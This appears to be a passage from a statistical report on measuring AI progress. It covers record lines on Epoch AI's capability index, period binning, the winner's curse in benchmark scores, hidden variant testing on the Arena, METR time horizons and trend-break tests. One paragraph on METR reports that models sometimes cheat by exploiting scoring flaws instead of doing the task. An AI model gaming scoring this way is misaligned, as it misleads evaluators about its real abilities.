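The table gives all four for six quarters of the ECI (own calculations from the September 2026 table).

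| Quarter | Record at end | Best release | Mean release | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2023 | 126.19 | 121.92 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 126.19 | 121.07 | 107.8 | 0 |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 126.19 | 118.31 | 103.6 | 0 |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 126.51 | 126.51 | 110.0 | 0.32 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 130.00 | 120.0 | 3.49 |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 136.64 | 121.4 | 6.64 |

The record stays flat through 2023, while the best release falls from quarter to quarter because no laboratory matched GPT-4. The best release then jumps by 8.2 points in early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus came out. This is the largest quarterly rise in the data, ahead of the 6.64 points for o1-mini's quarter. Claude 3 Opus raised the record by only 0.32 points, so nearly all of the jump comes from the weak quarter before it.

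A simple rule connects three of the columns:

M(e) = max(M(b), best release)

A period's gain is the best score among its releases minus the old record, or zero if that difference is negative. If a period contains a new record, its best score is also the record at the end of the period. Every quarter from January 2024 to June 2026 contains a new record, so the two calculations give identical charts for those quarters.

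With monthly periods, the best release and the record often differ. The score of the best release fell in 14 of the 39 months from April 2023 to June 2026 (own arithmetic). The table's only model for January 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.22. A monthly chart of the best release therefore drops 6.9 points from December to January and rises 8.0 points in February, although the best existing models had not changed in January. October 2023 has no models, so it has no best release or mean, but the record at the end of the month is still 126.19 and its gain is zero.

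### Why longer periods look smoother

The record line has no gain in 22 of the 39 months and in 3 of the 13 quarters. The only two complete calendar years in the window, 2024 and 2025, both have a gain. There is no gain from April to December 2023, so a bar for that part of the year would be empty.

Quarterly gains also vary less than monthly gains, relative to their average. The standard deviation is about 0.8 times the average for quarterly gains and about 1.7 times for monthly gains (own arithmetic).

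A period has no gain only if a single plateau covers all of it. The longest plateau in the table lasted 352 days, so every 12-month period after GPT-4's release contains a new record, whatever day it starts on. Only three plateaus lasted longer than a quarter, and only GPT-4's covered any whole calendar quarter. The plateau after o1 nearly covered the first quarter of 2025, but it ended on the last day, 31 March, which is the date Epoch AI gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that date were one day later, four of the 13 quarters would have no gain.

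In the drift model, the chance that a period contains no record equals the chance that a record stands that long. With progress of 14 points a year and a β of 2 points, that is 56% for a month, 17% for a quarter and 0.1% for a year. In practice, 56% of months and 23% of quarters had no record (own arithmetic). The quarterly share is higher than the model's because progress was much slower while GPT-4 led.

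Statisticians call the general operation temporal aggregation. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* traces its study to a 1972 paper by Amemiya and Wu. In the definition given by *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (2012), an analyst picks a number of time steps K and a weight for each, then replaces every K values with their weighted sum:

new value = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_K y_K

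If every weight is 1, the result is the total for the period, called the flow aggregate. A quarter's gain is the flow aggregate of its daily gains. The record at the end of a quarter is a weighted sum of the daily records, with a weight of 1 on the last day and 0 on all the others. The best release is not a sum with fixed weights, because the scores determine which model counts. Standard results about aggregation therefore apply to the record and the gain but not to the best release.

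*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a series looks different at different frequencies, and that aggregation makes series with many empty periods less patchy. Monthly ECI gains have many empty periods. Moreira explains in *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) that aggregation acts mainly as a low-pass filter, which removes short-lived ups and downs and leaves the long-run trend.

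If monthly gains were independent, adding three together would divide their relative spread by the square root of 3, from 1.7 to about 1.0. The actual figure is lower, at 0.8, because months without a gain tend to follow a month with one. The correlation between one month's gain and the next month's is −0.1, and with the gain two months later it is −0.2 (own arithmetic). With only 39 months of data, neither is clearly different from zero. But Moreira cites work by Silvestrini and Veredas showing that aggregation loses more information when neighbouring values are negatively correlated, so quarterly ECI gains may lose more monthly detail than their smoothness suggests.

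Aggregation also hides links between one period and the next. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) describes the effect for ARIMA models, a common family in which part of each value carries over into later ones. Combining k periods raises the carry-over factor to the power k. A monthly factor of one half becomes one eighth in quarterly data and about 0.0002 in yearly data (own arithmetic). If a good release made another one more likely in the following months, yearly data would barely show it.

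### Where the periods begin

A yearly grouping can start in any month. The next table shows the record line's yearly gains for three starting months (own calculations).

| Years start in | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 16.5 (2024) | 12.4 (2025) | |
| July | 3.8 (2023–24) | 17.5 (2024–25) | 15.0 (2025–26) |
| December | 10.5 (2023–24) | 16.4 (2024–25) | |

All three rows come from the same record line. Progress appears to slow when grouped by calendar year, to jump once and then continue steadily when grouped from July to June, and to accelerate when grouped from December to November.

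The rows for January and December differ mainly because of o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December 2024. Its 6.03-point gain falls in the first year if years start in January and in the second if they start in December. If OpenAI had released o1 fifteen days later, progress would have appeared to speed up between calendar years too, with gains of 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025.

Quarterly gains also depend on where the quarters start. The record line gained 3.5 points from January to March 2026 and 3.9 from April to June, which looks steady. But over a quarter running from February to April, it gained 6.64 points, exactly as much as in the quarter when o1-mini came out (own arithmetic).

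Geographers have long known that redrawing district boundaries can change results. *Modifiable Temporal Unit Problem (MTUP) and Its Effect on Space-Time Cluster Detection* (Cheng and Adepeju, 2014) describes the equivalent problem for time and divides it into three effects: aggregation (the length of the periods), segmentation (where the periods start) and boundary (where the data as a whole start and end).

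Cheng and Adepeju used software to search a year of crime reports from the London borough of Camden for unusual clusters in space and time. Four shoplifting clusters appeared whether they grouped the reports by day, week or month. Each grouping also gave a single burglary cluster, but in a different place each time. One burglary cluster appeared in weekly data only when the weeks started on a Tuesday or a Saturday. They suggest treating clusters that appear at every scale as the ones likely to be real.

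An analyst can also choose the starting point to get a particular result. *Temporal aggregation bias and Gerrymandering urban time series*, which uses noise measurements from Dublin, compares this to gerrymandering, or drawing electoral districts to get a desired outcome. Someone who wanted AI progress to look slower or faster could pick the row of the table above that shows what they want.

*The Series with Elastic Extents Problem (SWEEP)*, a set of slides on the same problem, notes that five-minute noise readings can be grouped into hours in twelve ways, and that a rising trend influences how much the choice matters. With the ECI record rising 14 points a year, starting every period one month later raises each end-of-period record by about 1.2 points on average. This shift would not change the gains if the line rose smoothly, but the line rises in steps, and moving a boundary can move a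 whole step into a neighboring period.

The boundary effect is strongest in 2023. GPT-4 gives that year a gain of 16.48 points, the same as for 2024, if the data start with LLaMA-65B in February, but the gain is zero if they start with GPT-4. The gain for 2026 looks small because the year is unfinished. The record line rose 7.41 points between the start of 2026 and 1 September, compared with 12.4 in all of 2025. Scaled to a full year, the same 7.41 points become 11.1 if the count stops on 1 September and 14.9 if it stops at the end of June (own arithmetic).

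Calculating the gain over the previous 12 months at the end of every month avoids having to choose a starting month. The gain is at most 3.8 points for every window that ends before September 2024, and between 12.4 and 20.0 points for every window that ends between December 2024 and June 2026 (own arithmetic). By Cheng and Adepeju's standard, the claim that progress sped up after September 2024 is more trustworthy than the claim that it was slower in 2025 than in 2024.

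Rolling windows have their own drawback, because each step affects them twice, once when it enters the window and again when it leaves. The 12-month gain fell from 20.0 points in August 2025 to 13.4 in September because the step to o1-mini, from September 2024, had dropped out of the window, not because any laboratory had a setback that month.

### What one value a year leaves out

Yearly values are common in summary reports. The main benchmark chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the best-performing model of each year as a percentage of human performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the value rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Two yearly points don't show whether the rise came in one leap or in many small steps.

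A timeline in the same chapter gives some of the missing detail, but in raw scores instead of as a share of human performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 63.8% in March 2025, GPT-5 later scored about 72.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 77.2% in September. On this evidence, at least part of the year's gain came in several moderate steps.

Grouping the ECI by year hides when the gains happened. The year-end records were 126.19 for 2023 and 142.67 for 2024, which look like one large jump if the chart joins them with a step and like steady progress if it uses a straight line. There were six records in 2024, and the last two, o1-mini and o1, supplied 77% of the year's gain. The straight line passes through 134.4 in the middle of 2024, when the actual record was 130.00 (own arithmetic).

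A binned chart can date a jump only to within one period, such as a year. The length of a plateau is twice as uncertain, because both ends are uncertain. If k periods in a row have no gain and the periods on either side do, the plateau lasted between k and k + 2 periods. GPT-4's lead included 10 calendar months without a gain, which puts its length between 10 and 12 months. Grouped by quarter, it included three quarters without a gain, which puts its length between 9 and 15 months. On a yearly chart, every year may have a gain, and then the chart shows only that the lead lasted less than two years.

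Grouping scores by period can hide temporary changes entirely. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model on the Arena by 174 points in May 2023, 7 points in August 2024 and 49 points in March 2026. Open-weight models almost caught up and then fell back, which a chart with one value a year could easily fail to show.

### Choosing a period

A reasonable rule is to make the period about twice as long as the typical tenure. The median tenure on the ECI is 49 days, so the rule gives about 98 days, or roughly one quarter. A 91-day window placed at random between the releases of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 has about a 3% chance of containing no new record, compared with about 50% for a 30-day window (own arithmetic).

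The rule has to use the tenures of the records on the charted line. Google beat its own best score every 118 days on average, so a chart of Google's record line needs periods of about eight months, which in practice means a year. The rule also assumes that tenures are similar throughout. GPT-4's lead leaves three quarters without a new record, and an analyst shouldn't lengthen the periods just to hide them, because the record did not change during that time.

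All the values should come from one edition of the index. GPT-4 scores 126 in the September table but 122 on a chart by Globaia that uses the November scores. That 4-point difference is larger than the average quarterly gain of 2.8 points.

It is often better not to group scores by period. The record line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 has 18 records with known dates, which fit easily on one chart. Readers need those dates to see when a jump happened, how long a record stood or which laboratory was first. Fitting a trend doesn't require grouping either. Repeating the current record for every day until the next one adds data points but no information.

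Moreira's tests suggest that binning does little to improve straight-line forecasts. He applied ten forecasting methods to 13 years of Portuguese public contracts for IT services, grouped into periods of six lengths from a day to a year. Linear regression missed the total by 16% to 17% at every length. Methods that feed their own forecasts back in as inputs were much more sensitive to the length of the period. Holt-Winters, one such method, missed by 426% with daily data.

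Binning is more useful when there are many scores and the question is about their average. It is also needed to compare scores with data available only by quarter. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Comparing these additions with gains on the ECI would require grouping the gains by quarter too.

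Such a comparison is weak evidence about causes. Moreira describes a result by Tiao and Wei in which one series affects another but not the reverse, yet aggregation makes the influence appear to run in both directions. This happens because a delay visible in daily or monthly data can disappear inside a longer period. If new computing capacity led to better models two months later, both would often fall in the same quarter, and the quarterly figures could not show which came first.

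## Measurement error and the bias of keeping the highest score

A benchmark score is an estimate, although the charts so far have treated it as exact. A test contains only some of the possible questions, and a model that takes it twice may get different answers right. If a model solves 79.2% of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points (own arithmetic), which is the typical distance between the score and the share of all similar tasks the model would solve. Errors like this push a record line upward and distort a scatter plot much less.

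### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose ten models are equally able, and each score has a random error that averages zero. The highest of the ten scores is still too high on average, because the model at the top is usually one that had good luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of two scores is too high by 0.56σ on average, the best of five by 1.16σ, the best of ten by 1.54σ and the best of 20 by 1.87σ. The average excess is smaller if the models differ in ability, since a weak model needs a lot of luck to come first, but it is never negative.

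Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500 (with repeats), ranked the models on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled the average down to the error of a 500-task test. Two systems tied for first among 173 entries at 79.2%, and the estimated excess in that score was 0.9 points. The estimate was 3.9 points on a 50-task benchmark and 0.1 on one with 988 tasks.

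They checked the method on simulated benchmarks, where they knew every model's true score. The winner's raw score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the corrected score was 0.21 points too high.

During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500. Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the 0.9-point inflation. Those seven may still be real, because the old record was inflated too and much of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But a 500-task test is too small to determine which model is better from differences of this size. In the random draws, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed system 26.4%.

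### How a lucky score stays on the line

The table below lists eight invented models, released one a month. Their true scores rise by exactly one point with each release, and the measurement errors add up to zero.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
| True score | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 |
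| Error | −1 | 0 | +4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Measured score | 49 | 51 | 56 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 58 |
| True record | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 57 |
| Measured record | 49 | 51 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 58 |

The true record rises in seven steps of one point. The measured record rises in three steps, of 2, 5 and 2 points, with a five-month plateau after C. Models D to G are all better than C, but none of them sets a measured record. On average the measured line is 1.25 points above the true one, although the average error in the scores is zero.

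Good luck in testing distorts the line more than bad luck does. With no error, C would have scored 52. Its four lucky points raise the line for five months, by 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Four unlucky points would have lowered the line by one point in March and made no difference afterwards, because D would have replaced C a month later. Later releases correct a line that is too low, but when the line is too high, the error shrinks only as better models catch up, and the line comes down only if somebody tests C again.

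If the frontier rises by g points a year, a record that is e points too high by luck can stand for about e/g extra years. On the ECI, where the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a record that is 2 points too high can stand for about 52 extra days (own arithmetic), which is about as long as the median record lasts.

Errors of constant size raise the record line without changing its long-run slope, but if scores get noisier, the inflation grows and looks like progress. The intervals on the ECI's records have widened from about ±1.6 points for o3 in April 2025 to about ±3.2 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the inflation is about one standard error, the widening adds roughly one point to a rise of 15.4 points (own arithmetic).

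### The ECI's steps against its intervals

The 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 average 2.1 points. Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives 90% intervals for 16 of the 18 records, and these extend on average 2.9 points below the score and 2.4 above it (own arithmetic). The average step is therefore no larger than the typical margin of error in the scores on either side of it.

In five of the 17 steps, the whole interval of the new record lies above the old record's score: those to o1-mini, o1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro fall short of this by 0.12 points or less, so the count could easily be eight. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals, but each scored inside the interval of the record it beat.

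This test treats the old record's score as exact. If the two intervals must not overlap, only o1-mini and o1 pass, and o1-mini passes partly because the model it beat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has no interval.

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in ability, and comparing them requires the error in the difference between their scores. The average interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the difference between two scores with independent errors has a standard deviation of about 2.3. A model that leads by 2.1 points would then have about an 83% chance of being the better one, and Claude Fable 5, which leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77, would have about a 61% chance (own arithmetic). The real errors are probably not independent, because the leading models take many of the same tests, and an error that raises both scores equally cancels out in the difference.

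A small lead on the index can disappear between editions. In Epoch AI's table from mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.55 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.72. In the September table, Opus 4.6 scored 154.98 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so Opus 4.6 set a new record according to the first table but fell 0.09 points short according to the second.

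The reversal doesn't change the record line, because GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6, scored higher in both editions. On a chart without GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.6 would be a record in the mid-2026 edition but not the September one. Claude Fable 5 became a record only in the September edition.

Eight of the records from o3 onwards can be compared across the two editions. Their scores shifted by an average of half a point, with shifts ranging from 0.04 points for o3 to 1.48 for Claude Fable 5 (own arithmetic). These shifts are much smaller than the intervals, presumably because the editions share most of their data, but they are large enough to remove a step of 0.3 or 0.5 points.

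The two tables also give different uncertainty intervals. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 152.30 to 163.09 in the mid-2026 table and from 153.30 to 156.55 in the September table. The earlier table gives GPT-5 an interval from 147.33 to 156.34, although GPT-5's score is 150 by definition. Part of the width of that table's intervals therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the scale as a whole, which moves all the models together and doesn't change their order. An analyst comparing steps with intervals has to know which errors the intervals include.

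### Highest scores chosen before plotting

The record line takes the maximum score over models, and each model's score is itself built from maxima, because Epoch AI keeps the model's best result on each benchmark across its settings. A model with more settings therefore has more chances at a high score. The mid-2026 table lists at least five settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least two for GPT-5.2 Pro.

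On a 100-question test where a model gets half the answers right, the standard error is 5 points. If all the settings were equally good, the best of five scores would be 5.8 points too high on average, and the best of two would be 2.8 points too high (own arithmetic). The real excess is probably smaller, because settings with more reasoning are often better and not every setting has a result on every test. Combining many benchmarks would remove ordinary random error, but it doesn't remove this excess, because taking the best result always pushes the score up.

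Developers can also choose among versions of a model before release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined private testing on the Arena, a site that rates models from users' votes. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the results. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, as the paper discloses.

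Singh and colleagues argue that publishing only the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the rating. Their simulated estimates of the effect are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a real test, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

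Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the lead changed in November 2024. A Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They think it unlikely that one company could take first place twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. On a record line, these changes would appear as a six-day plateau followed by a one-day plateau.

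Arena disputes much of this. It argues that the simulated gain depends on a spread that the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that the two copies' ratings have overlapping margins of error. It estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says that this fades as new votes come in after release. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to come from the same team, adds that the simulation mixes the gain from choosing a variant that really is better, which is part of a benchmark's job, with the gain from a lucky rating, and that only the second is a bias.

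Arena's estimate looks about right for the bias from luck alone. A rating based on 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. The Cohere copies had wider margins, about 20 points either side. If those are 95% intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical variants with the same margins would be rated about 22 points too high (own arithmetic). The top four companies on the Arena were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, so a bias of that size could decide which of them held the record.

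If fresh votes remove the bias from luck, as Arena argues, a record line built from current Arena ratings would lose that bias over time, but one built from each model's rating at launch would keep it. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena says it will mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes after release. Willison, a software developer and blogger, objects that Arena's first response skipped the main issue, that developers could test dozens of variants and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

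A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, and outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because similar variants tend to fail on the same questions. Their scores then rise and fall together, and trying more of them adds little chance of a lucky high score. In the cases the paper examines, 27 related variants required the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones.

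Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The first-placed model's lead on one version remained statistically supported after allowing for 13 to 17 hidden variants at two plausible levels of similarity, but not after allowing for 27. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 lacked statistical support even before allowing for any hidden variants. A record that beats the last one by a fraction of a point has the same problem, although neighbours in a ranking are not successive records.

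### Larger errors in METR's time horizons

When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in early 2026, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top is 4.3 times the bottom, or about two doublings. At roughly 4.5 ECI points per doubling, the interval spans about 9.5 points (own arithmetic), twice the width of the same model's interval on the September ECI.

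GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.5 times as long, but the upper end of each model's interval is about four times the lower end. METR's intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is ahead, because they allow for drawing a different set of tasks, and both models attempted the same ones.

The estimates also move when the test changes. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5's estimate was 289 minutes and GPT-5's was 138. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% on the new tasks, although the model had not changed. The record line changed too, partly because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models at first. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from o3 to Opus 4.5 in five steps that averaged a factor of 1.25. On the new tasks, it rose in two steps that averaged a factor of 1.6 (own arithmetic), because the table had no new estimates for three models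 that had set records in between on the old tasks.

The software that runs the test also affects the result. METR ran the old tasks on both its old system and its new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.4 times Sonnet 4.5's on the old system and 1.6 times on the new one (own arithmetic). METR attributes a small part of the total change to the software and most of it to the new tasks and chance.

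Another source of error is cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR runs each task six times. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and reviewers decide whether to change their scores. These decisions can change the horizon a lot because the success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's odds of success drop by 40% each time the task length doubles, and that counting the disputed runs as successes raises the success rate from 40% to 50% at some length. This raises the odds by half and makes the horizon 73% longer (own arithmetic). A dispute over one run in ten can therefore create a step as tall as most steps on the record line.

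Long tasks are the least reliable part of the measurement. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for only five and estimates the rest. A new record that depends on a few very long tasks is therefore more likely to change than an older one. Estimates can also change when METR finds a mistake in its calculations, as it did in March 2026.

### Why errors matter less in the scatter

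A line fitted to all the dots uses both lucky and unlucky scores, so random errors largely cancel. In the invented example, a least-squares line through the eight measured scores rises by 0.93 points a month, close to the true rate of 1, and the average measured score equals the true average.

Averaging reduces measurement error substantially, even with a few dozen models. The table has 24 models from spring 2026. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the error in their mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points (own arithmetic).

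Some errors don't cancel in the scatter plot either. If refitting the index stretches the scale, all the dots move together. If developers report only their best results, the dots as a whole are too high, and so is the trend line. One lucky score has less effect on the mean of the ten best models, since it adds only a tenth of its error, but the mean is still somewhat too high because those models are selected for their high scores.

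### Ways to correct the record line

The simplest correction is to draw a band around the line. An analyst samples a new score for every model from its interval, takes the highest, and repeats this many times. For the leading models in the September table, assuming independent normal errors, the highest sampled score averages 163.7, compared with the actual record of 162.48 (own arithmetic). The gap of 1.2 points estimates how much the record overstates the best model's true ability, and equals about a month of progress. The samples are based on scores that already include some luck, so the band sits too high, and the analyst should lower it by the same 1.2 points.

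From the same draws, Claude Fable 5 has about a 41% probability of being the best model and GPT-5.5 Pro about 24%, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for most of the rest (own arithmetic). A chart that shades the leaders by probability would show four contenders in the summer of 2026, where the record line shows one. Xu and colleagues put models in the same tier when the data can't separate them, and on SWE-bench Verified the top tier contains 13 of the 173 entries.

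Another method is shrinkage, which moves each score part of the way towards what the analyst would have expected of that model:

corrected score = expected score + w × (measured score − expected score)

The weight w is the share of the spread around the expected score that comes from real differences in ability. If w is one half and the expected scores come from the fitted line, model C's score in the example falls from 56 to about 54. Its plateau shrinks from five months to three, and the record line's average overestimate falls from 1.25 points to 0.3 (own arithmetic).

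But shrinkage also pulls down real breakthroughs. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored 136.64, while Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models was about 132.6. Moving its score halfway to the trend would have cut the step from 6.6 points to 4.6 (own arithmetic). An analyst can't tell from the score alone whether such a model was lucky or really that far ahead.

Testing the leader again on new tasks avoids this bias, because good luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Xu and colleagues imitated this by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the winner scored 2.4 points lower on the second half. However, each half has fewer tasks, so its scores have a larger error. A larger benchmark also reduces the bias, but halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times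 as many tasks.

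## Fitting a trend to the record line and testing for a real jump

A tall step on the record line can come from a long wait between releases, a lucky score or a lasting change in the pace of progress. Analysts try to tell these apart by fitting a trend to the records and checking whether the trend changes at the step. The September 2026 table has only 18 records from GPT-4 onwards, so the result can depend on a single model or on how the analyst lays out the data.

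### Four ways to prepare the same scores

For its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI ran the same tests on four versions of the scores: the named releases, the daily-max staircase, the daily-interpolated line that joins the records, and a "state of the art on release" version with one point for each record and no other models.

A least-squares fit gives every point the same weight, so the way the data is prepared determines how much each period counts. The table shows straight-line fits to the records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 under three of the four preparations (own calculations).

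| Preparation | Points | Weight of GPT-4's 352 days | Weight of the period since o1-mini | Fitted slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | 18 | 6% | 72% | 13.6 |
| Daily max | 1,184 | 30% | 54% | 12.4 |
| Daily interpolated | 1,184 | 30% | 54% | 12.7 |

GPT-4's year as the record holder counts as one point in the first version and 352 points in the other two. The first version gives the steepest line because most of its points come from after September 2024, when new records were frequent and progress was fast.

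Frequent releases can therefore look like faster progress in two ways. On a daily-max line, they shorten the lag behind the laboratories' best models, which raises the line. In the records-only version, they add points, so a busy year has more influence on the fitted line than a quiet one. Interpolation addresses both problems. Epoch AI took a similar precaution when it scored forecasts made from the records-only and named-release data. It averaged the errors both by release and by day, so that a month with four launches could not dominate.

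The named releases follow the laboratories' launch calendars, so they add points during a plateau, when the records-only version has none.

### How METR's doubling time depends on the starting year

METR also fits its trend to records only. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* keeps a model if its time horizon is longer than every earlier model's. Seventeen of the 33 models that METR measured on its old tasks count as state of the art, as do 11 of the 14 it measured on its new tasks.

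Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Across 13 frontier models released since 2019, they found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. They thought growth might have sped up in 2024, but when they left out their shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

Ten months later, with newer models and more tasks, the starting year mattered much more. The table gives the doubling times that METR published in January 2026. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the new-task figures, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and counting a month as 167 working hours, as Kwa and colleagues do.

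| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

If the horizon had grown at one steady rate since 2019, starting the fit later would give roughly the same doubling time with a wider margin of error. The shorter doubling times therefore point to a speed-up. The three fits aren't independent evidence of it, because they all include the 2024 models.

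The evidence is weakest for the fastest rate, the one fitted from 2024, because that fit has the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it. For the fit from 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days. The new tasks also account for part of the change. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for recent models, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it may be measuring slightly different trends with the old and new task sets. The 196 days in the new-task column mixes results from both sets, because METR didn't run pre-2023 models on the new tasks. All of these figures predate METR's correction of March 2026.

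The estimated doubling time depends at least as much on the subject of the tasks as on the starting year. In other domains, METR found doubling times from about three months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

### One line with a bend

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change in slope directly. It took the 17 records from its extended dataset, which runs from December 2021 to December 2025, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a date τ:

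score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The score rises by b points a year before τ and by b + c points a year after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, which was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

More parameters always improve a fit, so the test has to penalize them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per parameter to a measure of misfit, and lower values are better. The single line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6, which Epoch AI converts to an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the bend. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, gave a ratio of 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 records with replacement 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%.

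The intervals are wide. The earlier slope could be anywhere from 6 to 11 points a year, the later one from 13 to 18, and the speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

The 13.5 to 1 ratio overstates the evidence for the bend, because AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few points. The usual small-sample correction adds about 5.5 to the bent line's score and 1.8 to the single line's, which lowers the ratio to about 2 to 1 (own arithmetic). The earlier slope is also fitted to only six records, four of them from before 2023, where the scores are least certain.

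Ho and colleagues measured how often this kind of search finds an acceleration that isn't there. They generated artificial scores with a constant rate of progress, fitted a line with one bend and checked whether the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it. The method found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a speed-up had a 50% chance beforehand and the method always detected a real one, a detection would raise that probability to only about 72% (own arithmetic). On the real data, the method put a bend in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues used. That result isn't independent of Epoch AI's because the two analyses share many scores.

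### Two separate lines

The April 2026 study compared eight curves instead of running a single test. They included a straight line, a bent line, several gently accelerating curves and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early records, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its error on the records of the following months. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the average error over the next six months. To check how stable the ranking was, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily versions. Any curve that beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

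A pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in level and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. On the fourth, an index based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, one straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

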